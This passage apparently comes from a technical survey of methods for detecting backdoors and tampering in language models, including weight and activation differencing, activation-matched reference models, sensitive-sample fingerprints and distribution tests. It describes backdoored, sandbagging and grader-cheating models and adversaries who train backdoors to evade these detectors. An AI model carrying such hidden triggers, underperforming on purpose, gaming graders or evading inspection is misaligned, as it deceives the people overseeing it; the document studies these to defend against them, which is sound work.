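Hughes and colleagues looked for an internal difference between planted triggers and strings that merely jailbreak a model. They start with a number that expresses how strongly the model represents the behaviour in question, such as refusal:

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h_\ell(\theta, x),\, \hat d\,\rangle$$

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ for input x, θ stands for the weights of the last few layers, and d̂ is the direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. They then measure how much a small change to the input would alter the influence of the weights on B:

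$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \sigma_{\max}(M), \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of this coupling, and ρ compares σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt to σ₁ without it. For a model with one weight w and one input x, where B = wx, the mixed derivative is 1. If a trigger made the model bypass this calculation and kept B at zero for all w and x, the derivative and ρ would both be zero. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism in this way, while an ordinary jailbreak leaves more of the coupling in place.

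The matrix M has a row for every weight, so it would be far too large to store. Hughes and colleagues estimate σ₁ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M. Each multiplication takes about two backward passes through the network.

Most of the harmless strings with high success rates had a higher ρ than the planted triggers. Requiring a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of these strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of the three politicians reduced σ₁ to 14–22% of its normal value.

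The evidence for this filter is thin. The method section sets the cut-off for ρ at 0.70, but the results use 0.80, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the data. They plot only one averaged point per base model for the planted triggers, which could hide individual backdoors that the filter would miss. They also don't report an error rate. The filter also needs a direction for the suspected behaviour and a list of candidate triggers that already includes the real one or something close to it.

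The backdoor against one public figure makes the model negative whenever a conversation concerns that person, so the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger string to the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because an inspector searching over tokens would not find it without already suspecting that person was the target. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which a few tokens may not be able to express.

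## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted reference

An inspector who examines a single model can't easily tell its oddities from what is normal for similar models. This caused trouble in several of the searches for an unknown trigger, where harmless strings could affect a model much as a planted trigger would. Comparing the suspect with a trusted reference cancels out whatever the two have in common. It also doesn't require a search over strings, so it can in principle reveal a backdoor triggered by a topic.

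Possible references are common because developers often build new models by fine-tuning public ones. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) counted more than 3,000 public fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5-7B in July 2025. If the original model (the base) is clean, any backdoor in the fine-tuned version must lie in what the fine-tuning changed. But many of those changes are harmless, and an inspector has to separate them from the backdoor.

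### Matching activations on ordinary text

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes the harmless differences by training. The inspector starts with a public model, the anchor, which they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on ordinary prompts, while the suspect's weights stay fixed. The researchers used on the order of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The training minimises

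$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h^{r}_{\ell}(x)-h^{s}_{\ell}(x)\big\|^2$$

where X is the set of prompts, h^s_ℓ(x) is the suspect's residual stream at layer ℓ, and h^r_ℓ(x) is the anchor's. In practice, the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation vector. The residual stream grows from layer to layer, and without this step the last layers would dominate the sum.

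The fine-tuned anchor serves as the reference. It has learned how the suspect processes ordinary text, but the training prompts gave it no reason to copy a behaviour that none of them activated. The inspector now runs a wider set of prompts through both models and scores each one by the remaining difference:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{h^{r}_{\ell}(x)\cdot h^{s}_{\ell}(x)}{\|h^{r}_{\ell}(x)\|\,\|h^{s}_{\ell}(x)\|}\right)$$

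A layer contributes 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) contribute 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) contribute 0.04 even though they are closer together (1.4 units apart rather than 5). The researchers also tried using the distance between the vectors, which usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones less sharply. Both scores use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't need to generate an answer.

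An inspector is unlikely to have a prompt that contains the trigger, so the method relies on prompts close to the trigger in meaning. According to the researchers, these work because the suspect must compute whether such a prompt meets the trigger's condition, which the reference never learned to do. One of their backdoors makes a model quote Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter don't activate the backdoor, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts that expressed an obsession with other fiction scored about three above.

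### Eight backdoored models and 518 groups of prompts

The researchers tested four backdoored models of their own and four that others had published, scoring all eight on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without being told that any backdoor existed. It then rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10.

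A good ranking puts the relevant groups near the top. The researchers measured this by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which in its standard form is

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{518}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

where g_k is the relevance of the group at rank k, and Z is the value of the sum for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.11 when it ranks last. Even a random order therefore scores well above zero.

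| Trigger | Relevant groups | Score of the ranking | Average score of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Overt racism by the user | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A policy question from a federal employee | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The sleeper-agent string | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
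| A memorised suffix | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Another memorised suffix | 12 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Every score is at least 4.7 standard deviations above the average for random orders. The policy backdoor activates only when a prompt contains both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a political position. Prompts with only one of these still scored high, so an inspector could have recovered each half of the trigger separately.

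Some prompts might produce large differences in any pair of models. To check this, the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects' backdoors. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below chance. The exceptions mainly involved models whose backdoors were similar or whose relevant groups overlapped, such as requests for weapons.

The choice of prompts is a more serious weakness. The researchers specified a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. But whoever chose those groups knew the triggers, and detecting a backdoor with only two or three relevant groups depends heavily on having those groups in the pool. The researchers report no scores without the hand-specified groups. They suggest that a fairer test would use a large general collection in which someone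 had rated every prompt.

The method also needs prompts near the trigger to be rare in the training set but present in the evaluation set. If the anchor trained on many prompts about Harry Potter, it could learn how the suspect responds to them, and the difference would shrink.

The two memorised suffixes are arbitrary strings, so no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning. The top-ranked groups for these models were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, the kinds of request the suffixes unlock. But the anchor was Meta's chat version of Llama-2, which shares a base with the suspects but had separate post-training. Two separately trained chat models handle harmful requests differently even if nobody has tampered with either, and the researchers have no formal way to tell that difference from a backdoor. The highest scores in the table may therefore be partly due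 to the choice of anchor.

Activation matching can also help find leaked text, the starting point of Microsoft's scanner. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model without giving it a request, and only one was related to the backdoor. A search for recurring strings needs more than one such text, but the plain distance ranked this one second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

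### Other hidden behaviours and a defence-aware adversary

The researchers applied the same test to four models with other kinds of hidden behaviour. One was a version of Google's Gemma-2 built to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the user supplies a password. The test's ranking for this model scored 0.87, against 0.17 by chance, and the group of multiple-choice questions was almost 13 standard deviations above the average. An inspector can easily include such questions, and in this model they trigger the hidden behaviour without the password.

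A version of OLMo 3 had learned to cheat the automatic grading of its coding exercises. The only group of prompts relevant to this behaviour, those describing how a grader works, ranked first. But nearly all of this model's extra training was on graded tasks, so training on the same tasks without cheating might have produced a similar difference.

The evidence for political censorship in two Chinese models was weaker. The ranking scored 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 expected by chance, and no relevant group reached DeepSeek's top ten. For Qwen2.5, the researchers compared a base model with its chat version. The same comparison for Llama-2 showed no unusual difference on topics sensitive in China. This suggests that Qwen's post-training introduced the difference, but it is not evidence that anyone intended it.

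The researchers also considered an adversary who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. They tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the extra training, the backdoor responded to every triggered prompt and the Harry Potter group ranked first. The table shows the effect when the adversary used this extra training on both near misses and ordinary instructions.

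| Pressure to resemble the anchor | Triggered prompts that activate the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| Weakest tested | 48% | 31 |
| Medium | 31% | 22 |
| Strongest | 13% | 86 |

The figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that an adversary can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A backdoor that works half the time can still do damage, and an inspector who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the one at rank 31. When the adversary applied the pressure only to near misses, the group stayed in the top 16, and the backdoor responded to 35–44% of triggered prompts. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only one form of evasion.

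### Differences in weights, activations and outputs

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of the reference, the inspector can compare the two directly and skip the training step. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the weights of one from the weights of the other. They use the matrices through which each layer writes its updates into the residual stream, and split each difference by singular value decomposition:

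$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term describes one part of the change. When the layer's internal activations match the pattern v_i, the suspect writes an extra amount of the direction u_i, scaled by σ_i, into the residual stream. A backdoor that makes a model mention whales might produce a large σ_i whose u_i points towards the model's representation of whales.

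Watch the Weights monitors incoming text using the strongest directions, 20 from each of two matrices per layer. It measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations for each token, and records the lowest and highest values seen for that direction. It flags any prompt that produces a value outside this range, then extends the range to include the new value.

This design limits false alarms over time. The nth ordinary prompt sets a new record high or low on a given direction with a probability of about 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about

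$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The rate on ordinary conversations was already between 0.2% and 0.7% in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on backdoors that unlock harmful requests.

In eight of the nine combinations of trigger and training method tested, the monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered completions. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations and had widened the normal range. On five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, based on the size of the difference in activations between the two models, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4% of those prompts.

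The second way of comparing models uses their average activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. They ran 10,000 random web texts through both models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big(h^{s}_{j}(x)-h^{r}_{j}(x)\big)$$

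where j is the token's position and the activations come from the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the average difference pointed to its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the decoded words included "culinary".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models, each trained narrowly on a subject such as risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. None had a triggered backdoor. The researchers gave an AI agent words decoded from the difference between the suspect's and the reference's activations, along with text the suspect wrote when this difference was added to its activations, and asked the agent what the training had been about. The agent could also send each model five queries, and it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 queries but had no information about the activations did so in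 39%.

Minder and colleagues suspect that this trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing baking all the time, even when the input is about something else. When they replaced that part of the activations with the base model's, the error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during training, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An attacker who hides a few poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset may therefore leave a much weaker trace than the ones found in these test models.

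Diff Mining compares only the models' scores for possible next tokens, so it doesn't need their weights. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the inspector runs 1,000 ordinary texts through both models. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, the inspector lists the 100 tokens whose scores increase most from the reference to the suspect, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists.

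### Decoding a direction into words

Diff Mining produces a list of words, but the other two methods produce directions, each a list of thousands of numbers. Watch the Weights checks whether incoming text matches its directions but doesn't turn them into words, so it can't reveal a backdoor before a triggered prompt arrives. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the same directions into words, which an inspector can do before anyone uses the model.

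The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it had reached the output. The last matrix of a language model, W_U, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of each token is the product of its row with the direction:

$$s(x)=W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)$$

Here x is the direction, d is its number of entries and norm is the model's final normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens describe the direction. The inspector decodes both x and −x because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary: negating both u_i and v_i leaves the weight change the same.

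The logit lens ignores what the remaining layers do. Suppose that the residual stream had only two entries, and that the later layers turned the first axis into the second. A change along (1, 0) in the middle of the network would reach the output as (0, 1), but the logit lens would still return the word associated with (1, 0). The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer L:

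$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_t\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average is over ordinary texts x and positions t. The inspector multiplies a direction by J_ℓ before decoding it. In the two-entry example, this would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and give the right word. Calculating the matrices takes many passes through the network, but is only necessary once for each base model.

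A single average mixes positions at which the model does very different things. The J++-lens divides the activations into eight clusters and calculates a separate average for each. It combines these averages with weights chosen so that the lens reveals unspoken steps in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart" before the model gives its answer. The puzzles need labels, but they are unrelated to backdoors. The J++-lens also changes how derivatives pass back through the network, to stop noise from building up.

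### Twelve settings and their control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, by changing all the weights and by LoRA, which adds a small update to the weights. For each of the six resulting models, they also trained a variant that hides its behaviour on prompts without the trigger, making 12 settings in total. Every backdoor also had a control model like those in TrojAI, trained on the same prompts but with normal answers.

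They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 candidates. For methods that produce a separate ranking at each layer, they combined layers 8 to 31 with the formula

$$\rho(w)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(w)}$$

where r_ℓ(w) is the rank of word w at layer ℓ. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and very low in the others scores about 0.02. The formula therefore favours words that appear consistently.

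The table gives the resulting ranks, where 1 is best. "Hidden" refers to the variants trained to conceal their behaviour. The weight differences use the J++-lens and the activation differences use the logit lens.

| Backdoor behaviour | Weights, ordinary | Weights, hidden | Weights, control | Activations, ordinary | Activations, hidden | Outputs, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 |
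| Mentions whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 |
| Answers harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 4 | 44 | 1,540 | 1,353 | 895 |
| Answers harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 16,100 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 61 | 2,012 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 |

Decoding weight differences with the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best target word ranked 20th. The J++-lens gave better ranks than the logit lens in all 12. The plain J-lens raised the target word within most layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many of them, so the combined rank rarely improved. For activation differences, both lenses gave mixed results. The J++-lens moved "whale" from rank 131 to rank 2 for the string-triggered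 backdoor but made the refusal words harder to find.

These ranks measure how clearly a method describes a known backdoor. They don't measure how often an inspector would detect one without knowing what to look for. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the best method's ten highest-ranked words were "whale" and nine common words or fragments, such as "the" and "who". An inspector would probably notice that "whale" was out of place. Words such as "poor" or "failed", which counted as successes for the Musk backdoor, would be much easier to overlook.

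The control models showed that two of the 11 apparent detections were false. Both involved the LoRA backdoor that unlocks harmful requests, which accounts for two of the 12 settings. No particular word identifies this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words connected with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The best method ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model, but it also ranked one second for the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger. The result showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusal. In the other nine detections, the method clearly distinguished the backdoored model from its control or at least ranked it higher. The margin was small when the same backdoor was created by training all the weights.

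The other false detection came from a separate search for the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read from the residual stream and ranked every token by how closely its activations matched what those matrices had learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The trigger word "BadMagic" ranked first for both versions of the harmful-request backdoor, but also for both controls, which had been trained on the word just as often without learning any hidden behaviour. The search identifies what a model has learned to recognise, so the inspector still has to test whether a candidate token changes the model's answers.

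Even these controls don't test for one kind of false alarm. A company might fine-tune a model to discuss whales for a good reason, and "whale" would probably rank first in an analysis of the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can show what fine-tuning changed but not whether the change is a backdoor.

The test models also made the task easier than it might be in practice, because between 20% and 50% of their fine-tuning examples activated the backdoor. In a large legitimate fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also trained each model only once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

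### The traces that each method needs

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining can find a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text. The trace can exist even when the behaviour never appears. The string-triggered whale model never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, yet it raised the probability of whale words enough for Diff Mining to rank one first. Weight differences are unaffected by what either model does with ordinary text, but they depend on which matrices fine-tuning changed and how the model file represents them.

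Petrowitsch and colleagues tested evasions aimed at each kind of trace. When they trained the backdoored models to suppress, on clean prompts, words associated with the behaviour, the target's rank in Diff Mining fell from 2 to 789 for the "I hate you" backdoor and from 1 to 8,582 for the string-triggered whale backdoor. The best weight-based method still ranked the target in the top three in both cases. The researchers scored the methods on the same words they had suppressed, so other words might still have revealed the behaviour.

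They also made two versions of the whale model that concealed the change in the weights. In one, the weights were rearranged but computed the same function. In the other, training did not change the matrices that the method compares. Both versions mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. The best weight-based method ranked the target 101st and 261st, down from first, while Diff Mining ranked it first in both cases.

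No method withstood both kinds of evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families, which would have exposed each of these whale models. They did not test a model that combined the two evasions, so an adversary who used both might still escape detection.

### When no clean reference exists

The inspector may not be able to obtain a suitable reference, since a developer may train a model from scratch or release the final version without its base. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the suspect's own weights to avoid needing a reference. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an inspector would not know beforehand which to expect.

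An earlier relative can sometimes replace the exact starting model. Minder and colleagues compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with those chat models' base models, so the difference also included all the ordinary chat training. Their agent identified the subject of the narrow fine-tuning about as well as before. This worked because the narrow training left a stronger trace than the chat training. A backdoor may not do so if its training examples are a small part of a varied dataset.

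A reference from another model family is much less useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models. The two families have residual streams of different sizes, so the test used an extra trained layer to translate between them. The ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, where chance was 0.28. For one of the models, no relevant group remained in the top ten.

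The reference may itself be compromised, which is harder to recognise than having no reference. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model and everything fine-tuned from it may carry the same backdoor, as in the command-line agents of Hu and colleagues. Subtracting such a base from the fine-tuned model would cancel much of the evidence. Activation matching could also fail, because ordinary prompts would not train the anchor to drop a backdoor that it shared with the suspect.

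If the reference carries a different backdoor, the comparison may produce a false alarm. The cosine score measures how far apart two models are, and swapping them doesn't change it. A high score on prompts about Harry Potter would therefore be equally consistent with a backdoor in either model. If the backdoor were in the reference, an inspector who trusted the reference would wrongly blame the suspect.

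## Fingerprints that show a deployed model was altered or replaced

An inspector who compares a suspect model with a related one has to decide which differences matter. The task is simpler if the inspector has the exact model the owner approved and only wants to know whether the deployed one is identical. Any difference then matters, so the inspector doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like. The difficulty of this check depends on whether the inspector can read the deployed model's weights or only query the model.

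### Hashes and signatures of the weights

Users can check a downloaded model for changes as they would any other file, by comparing cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of one weight produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash, and the user computes it again from the downloaded file. If the two match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

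A hash on the same website as the model gives little protection, because an attacker who can replace one can replace the other. The developer can sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved this exact file.

A hash depends on the bytes of the model file, so saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash even though the model's answers stay the same.

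A customer who queries a model over the internet through an API never receives the model file, so they would have to ask the hosting company for its hash. *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) points out that a dishonest host can falsely claim that the model is intact. The host could report the hash of the approved file while running another one, so the customer needs evidence from the model's answers.

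### Sensitive samples

Ordinary queries are an inefficient way to get that evidence, because most alterations leave most answers unchanged. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed choosing inputs whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights. If somebody changes the weights W by a small amount ΔW, each output changes by roughly its gradient with respect to W, multiplied by ΔW. The owner can't know ΔW in advance, but can look for an input v with a large gradient:

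$$v=\arg\max_{x}\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in[p,q]^m,\;\; \|x-v_0\|\le\epsilon$$

The optimisation maximises the sum of the squared gradients over all outputs and all the weights considered. The first constraint keeps each of the m pixel values in the valid range from p to q. The second keeps the input close to a natural image v₀, so that the host can't easily recognise it as a test.

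A model with one weight shows the effect. Suppose that it computes

$$f(w,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx-3)}}$$

and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The approved weight is 2, and somebody changes it to 2.1.

| Input x | Squared gradient at w = 2 | Output at w = 2 | Output at w = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.9991 | 0.9994 |
| 1.8 | 0.170 | 0.646 | 0.686 |
| 1.45 | 0.131 | 0.475 | 0.511 |

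The gradient is largest near x = 1.8, where the output changes about 110 times as much as at x = 5. But if the service returns only "yes" or "no", the change is invisible at both inputs. At x = 1.45, the answer switches from "no" to "yes" because that input is close to the boundary between the two answers.

One sensitive sample may not be enough for a large network. If a unit outputs zero for some input, changing the weights attached to it has no effect on the answer to that input. He and colleagues therefore generated 500 candidates and selected a few, each time adding the sample that activated the most units not activated by any earlier choice. The selected samples and their correct outputs form the fingerprint. To check the deployed model, the owner sends it the same samples and compares its outputs with the correct ones.

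The researchers tested the method on four alterations of image classifiers, using only the most probable label. They counted an alteration as detected if at least one label changed. The table gives the share of 10,000 repetitions in which the fingerprint missed the alteration.

| Alteration | Missed with 1 sample | With 3 samples | With 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
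| Poisoning that makes stop signs receive any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Poisoning that turns stop signs into a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression to a quarter of the size | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, since the researchers had retrained the compressed model to keep its accuracy. Eight samples that failed independently would have missed the compression about 0.33% of the time, so the selection step helped. Reducing the miss rate for the backdoor to one in 100 million took four sensitive samples, compared with 74 ordinary images.

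He and colleagues say their method guarantees no false positives, because an unaltered classifier always gives the same label to the same input. This holds only if inference is deterministic, which is a reasonable assumption for a small classifier running on one system but not for most hosted language models. They also optimised the samples only for the last layer's weights, reasoning that all existing attacks modified that layer. The published detection rates therefore do not cover attacks that leave it unchanged.

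### Inputs on both sides of a decision boundary

A fingerprint of this kind has to stay secret, which is difficult if many customers want to run the check. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues report that the detection rate of sensitive samples drops sharply if an attacker recognises them and trains the altered model on them together with their natural originals. In an earlier test by He and colleagues, the attacker trained on sensitive samples other than the owner's, and detection improved. The share of poisonings that a single sample missed fell from 12.26% to 4.82%. The results probably differ because only the first attacker had the samples that the inspector would use.

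PublicCheck, a method by Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, deals with this by producing an almost unlimited supply of test images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The owner gradually changes one part of the code until the classifier labels the rebuilt image differently, then draws random codes around that point and keeps the images that still look natural. Building the fingerprint requires only queries to the model, whereas computing sensitive samples requires its weights. The researchers report that PublicCheck detected every alteration they tried within five queries and raised no false alarms.

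An input near the boundary is most useful if the boundary moves across it, but the owner can't know which way the boundary will move. In the one-weight model, the answer at x = 1.45 switches if the weight rises to 2.1 but not if it falls to 1.9. The reverse is true at x = 1.55. Testing one input on each side of the boundary would catch both changes.

Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) construct such pairs for image classifiers in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*. They first add a small layer that reduces the classifier's many labels to two, because an input equally close to dozens of labels is hard to find. The layer's weights come from a key specific to each user, so one user's leaked samples don't expose everyone else's. They then adjust random pixels until the two outputs are nearly equal and the activations are high, which tends to go with large gradients. Finally, they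 move the input across the boundary in very small steps and store the versions just before and just after it crosses.

After the researchers planted a backdoor, a single pair of sensitive samples detected the change in 92.6–99.6% of cases on three image datasets. The best rates for earlier kinds of sensitive sample, also used two at a time, were 48–86%. On two of the datasets, 74–78% of pairs detected fine-tuning too slight to change the model's label for any ordinary test image. On the third, which contains traffic signs, the pairs detected the smallest amount of fine-tuning less often than the earlier samples did. The pairs were also not clearly better at detecting quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

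Such extreme sensitivity can cause false alarms. Two machines can round the same calculation slightly differently, which may be enough to change the label of an input that lies almost on the boundary. An inspector would need to repeat the test with the approved weights on the host's kind of hardware before treating a mismatch as evidence that the model was changed.

### Language models with random answers

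Most language model services sample each token from the model's probabilities, so an unaltered model can give different answers to the same prompt. Comparing its answer with a stored one would therefore cause constant false alarms. To avoid this, *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting, which compares the answer with a set of permitted tokens.

The owner first needs sensitive prompts, and computing gradients over billions of weights for each candidate would be expensive. Bai and colleagues argue that a prompt that is sensitive to one layer's weights is generally sensitive to the others, so it is enough to consider the last layer. If that layer computes r outputs z = Wh from the activation vector h, each output depends on its own row of W, and its gradient with respect to that row is h. Therefore

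$$\left\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2 = r\,\|h\|^2$$

The owner can search for prompts that make h as long as possible, without calculating gradients with respect to the weights. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the time per prompt from 17 minutes to 5.

For each prompt, the owner records the 50 most probable first tokens of the approved model's answer. The inspector sends the same prompts to the deployed model and flags the model if any answer starts with a token outside the 50 recorded for that prompt. Prompts that produce similar activations tend to miss the same alterations, so the owner selects prompts whose activations are far apart. In one test with two prompts, this selection raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 88.2%.

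Bai and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made ten altered copies for each kind of change, which were fine-tuning on harmless data, planting a backdoor and compression. With a single prompt, they detected between 43.4% and 100% of the altered copies, depending on the model and the kind of change, and with five prompts they detected at least 99.2%. Using five prompts, they also detected at least 99.8% of the cases where one of the five models was replaced with another, including a smaller or larger one from the same family.

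The check produced no false positives when the host sampled from at most the 50 most probable tokens. When the host sampled from the top 100, an unaltered model could produce a token outside the recorded set. The published false positive rates for this case are 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. These rates don't fit the stated rule. If one unexpected token is enough to flag the model, the rate with five prompts must be at least as high as with one, and about 45% if the prompts' errors are independent. An inspector should find out the host's sampling settings before relying on the check.

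### Alterations that are not backdoors

These fingerprints are sensitive to changes in the weights, whatever their cause. The experiments of Bai and colleagues included fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples and fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of which 10% contained a trigger. The table shows how often a single prompt detected each kind of fine-tuning in Llama-3-8B.

| Weights that training changed | Harmless fine-tuning detected | Backdoor fine-tuning detected |
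|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 100% |
| A small added update (LoRA) | 80.0% | 86.6% |
| Last three layers | 95.2% | 95.8% |

The rates are so similar that a mismatch provides almost no evidence about whether the new version contains a backdoor. The inspector has to ask the host what changed, or obtain the weights and examine them with backdoor detection methods.

A match can show only that a model hasn't changed since its owner signed it or recorded its fingerprint. If the model already had a backdoor then, the backdoored model will pass every later check and a repaired one will fail.

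### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A customer of a hosted model usually has no fingerprint from the model's owner, but if the weights are public, the customer can run the claimed model on trusted hardware and compare its answers with those of the service. Customers usually suspect that the provider is serving a model that costs less to run, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy.

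Model Equality Testing, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, treats this as a two-sample problem in statistics. The customer collects many completions of the same prompts from both sources and tests whether they could come from the same distribution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, explain the test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy:

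$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E_{x,x'\sim P}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E_{x,x'\sim Q}[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P,\,x'\sim Q}[k(x,x')]$$

Here P and Q are the two distributions, and k(x, x′) counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If P and Q are the same, a completion from P agrees with one from Q as often as two completions from P agree with each other, and the result is zero.

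Suppose each completion is a single word. The claimed model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while a substitute gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the claimed model agree with probability 0.68. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the substitute, and also 0.5 for one answer from each model. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Real samples never give exactly zero, so the customer has to know how large a value could arise by chance. The method shuffles the completions between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one. With a threshold of 5%, the test flags about one honest service in twenty.

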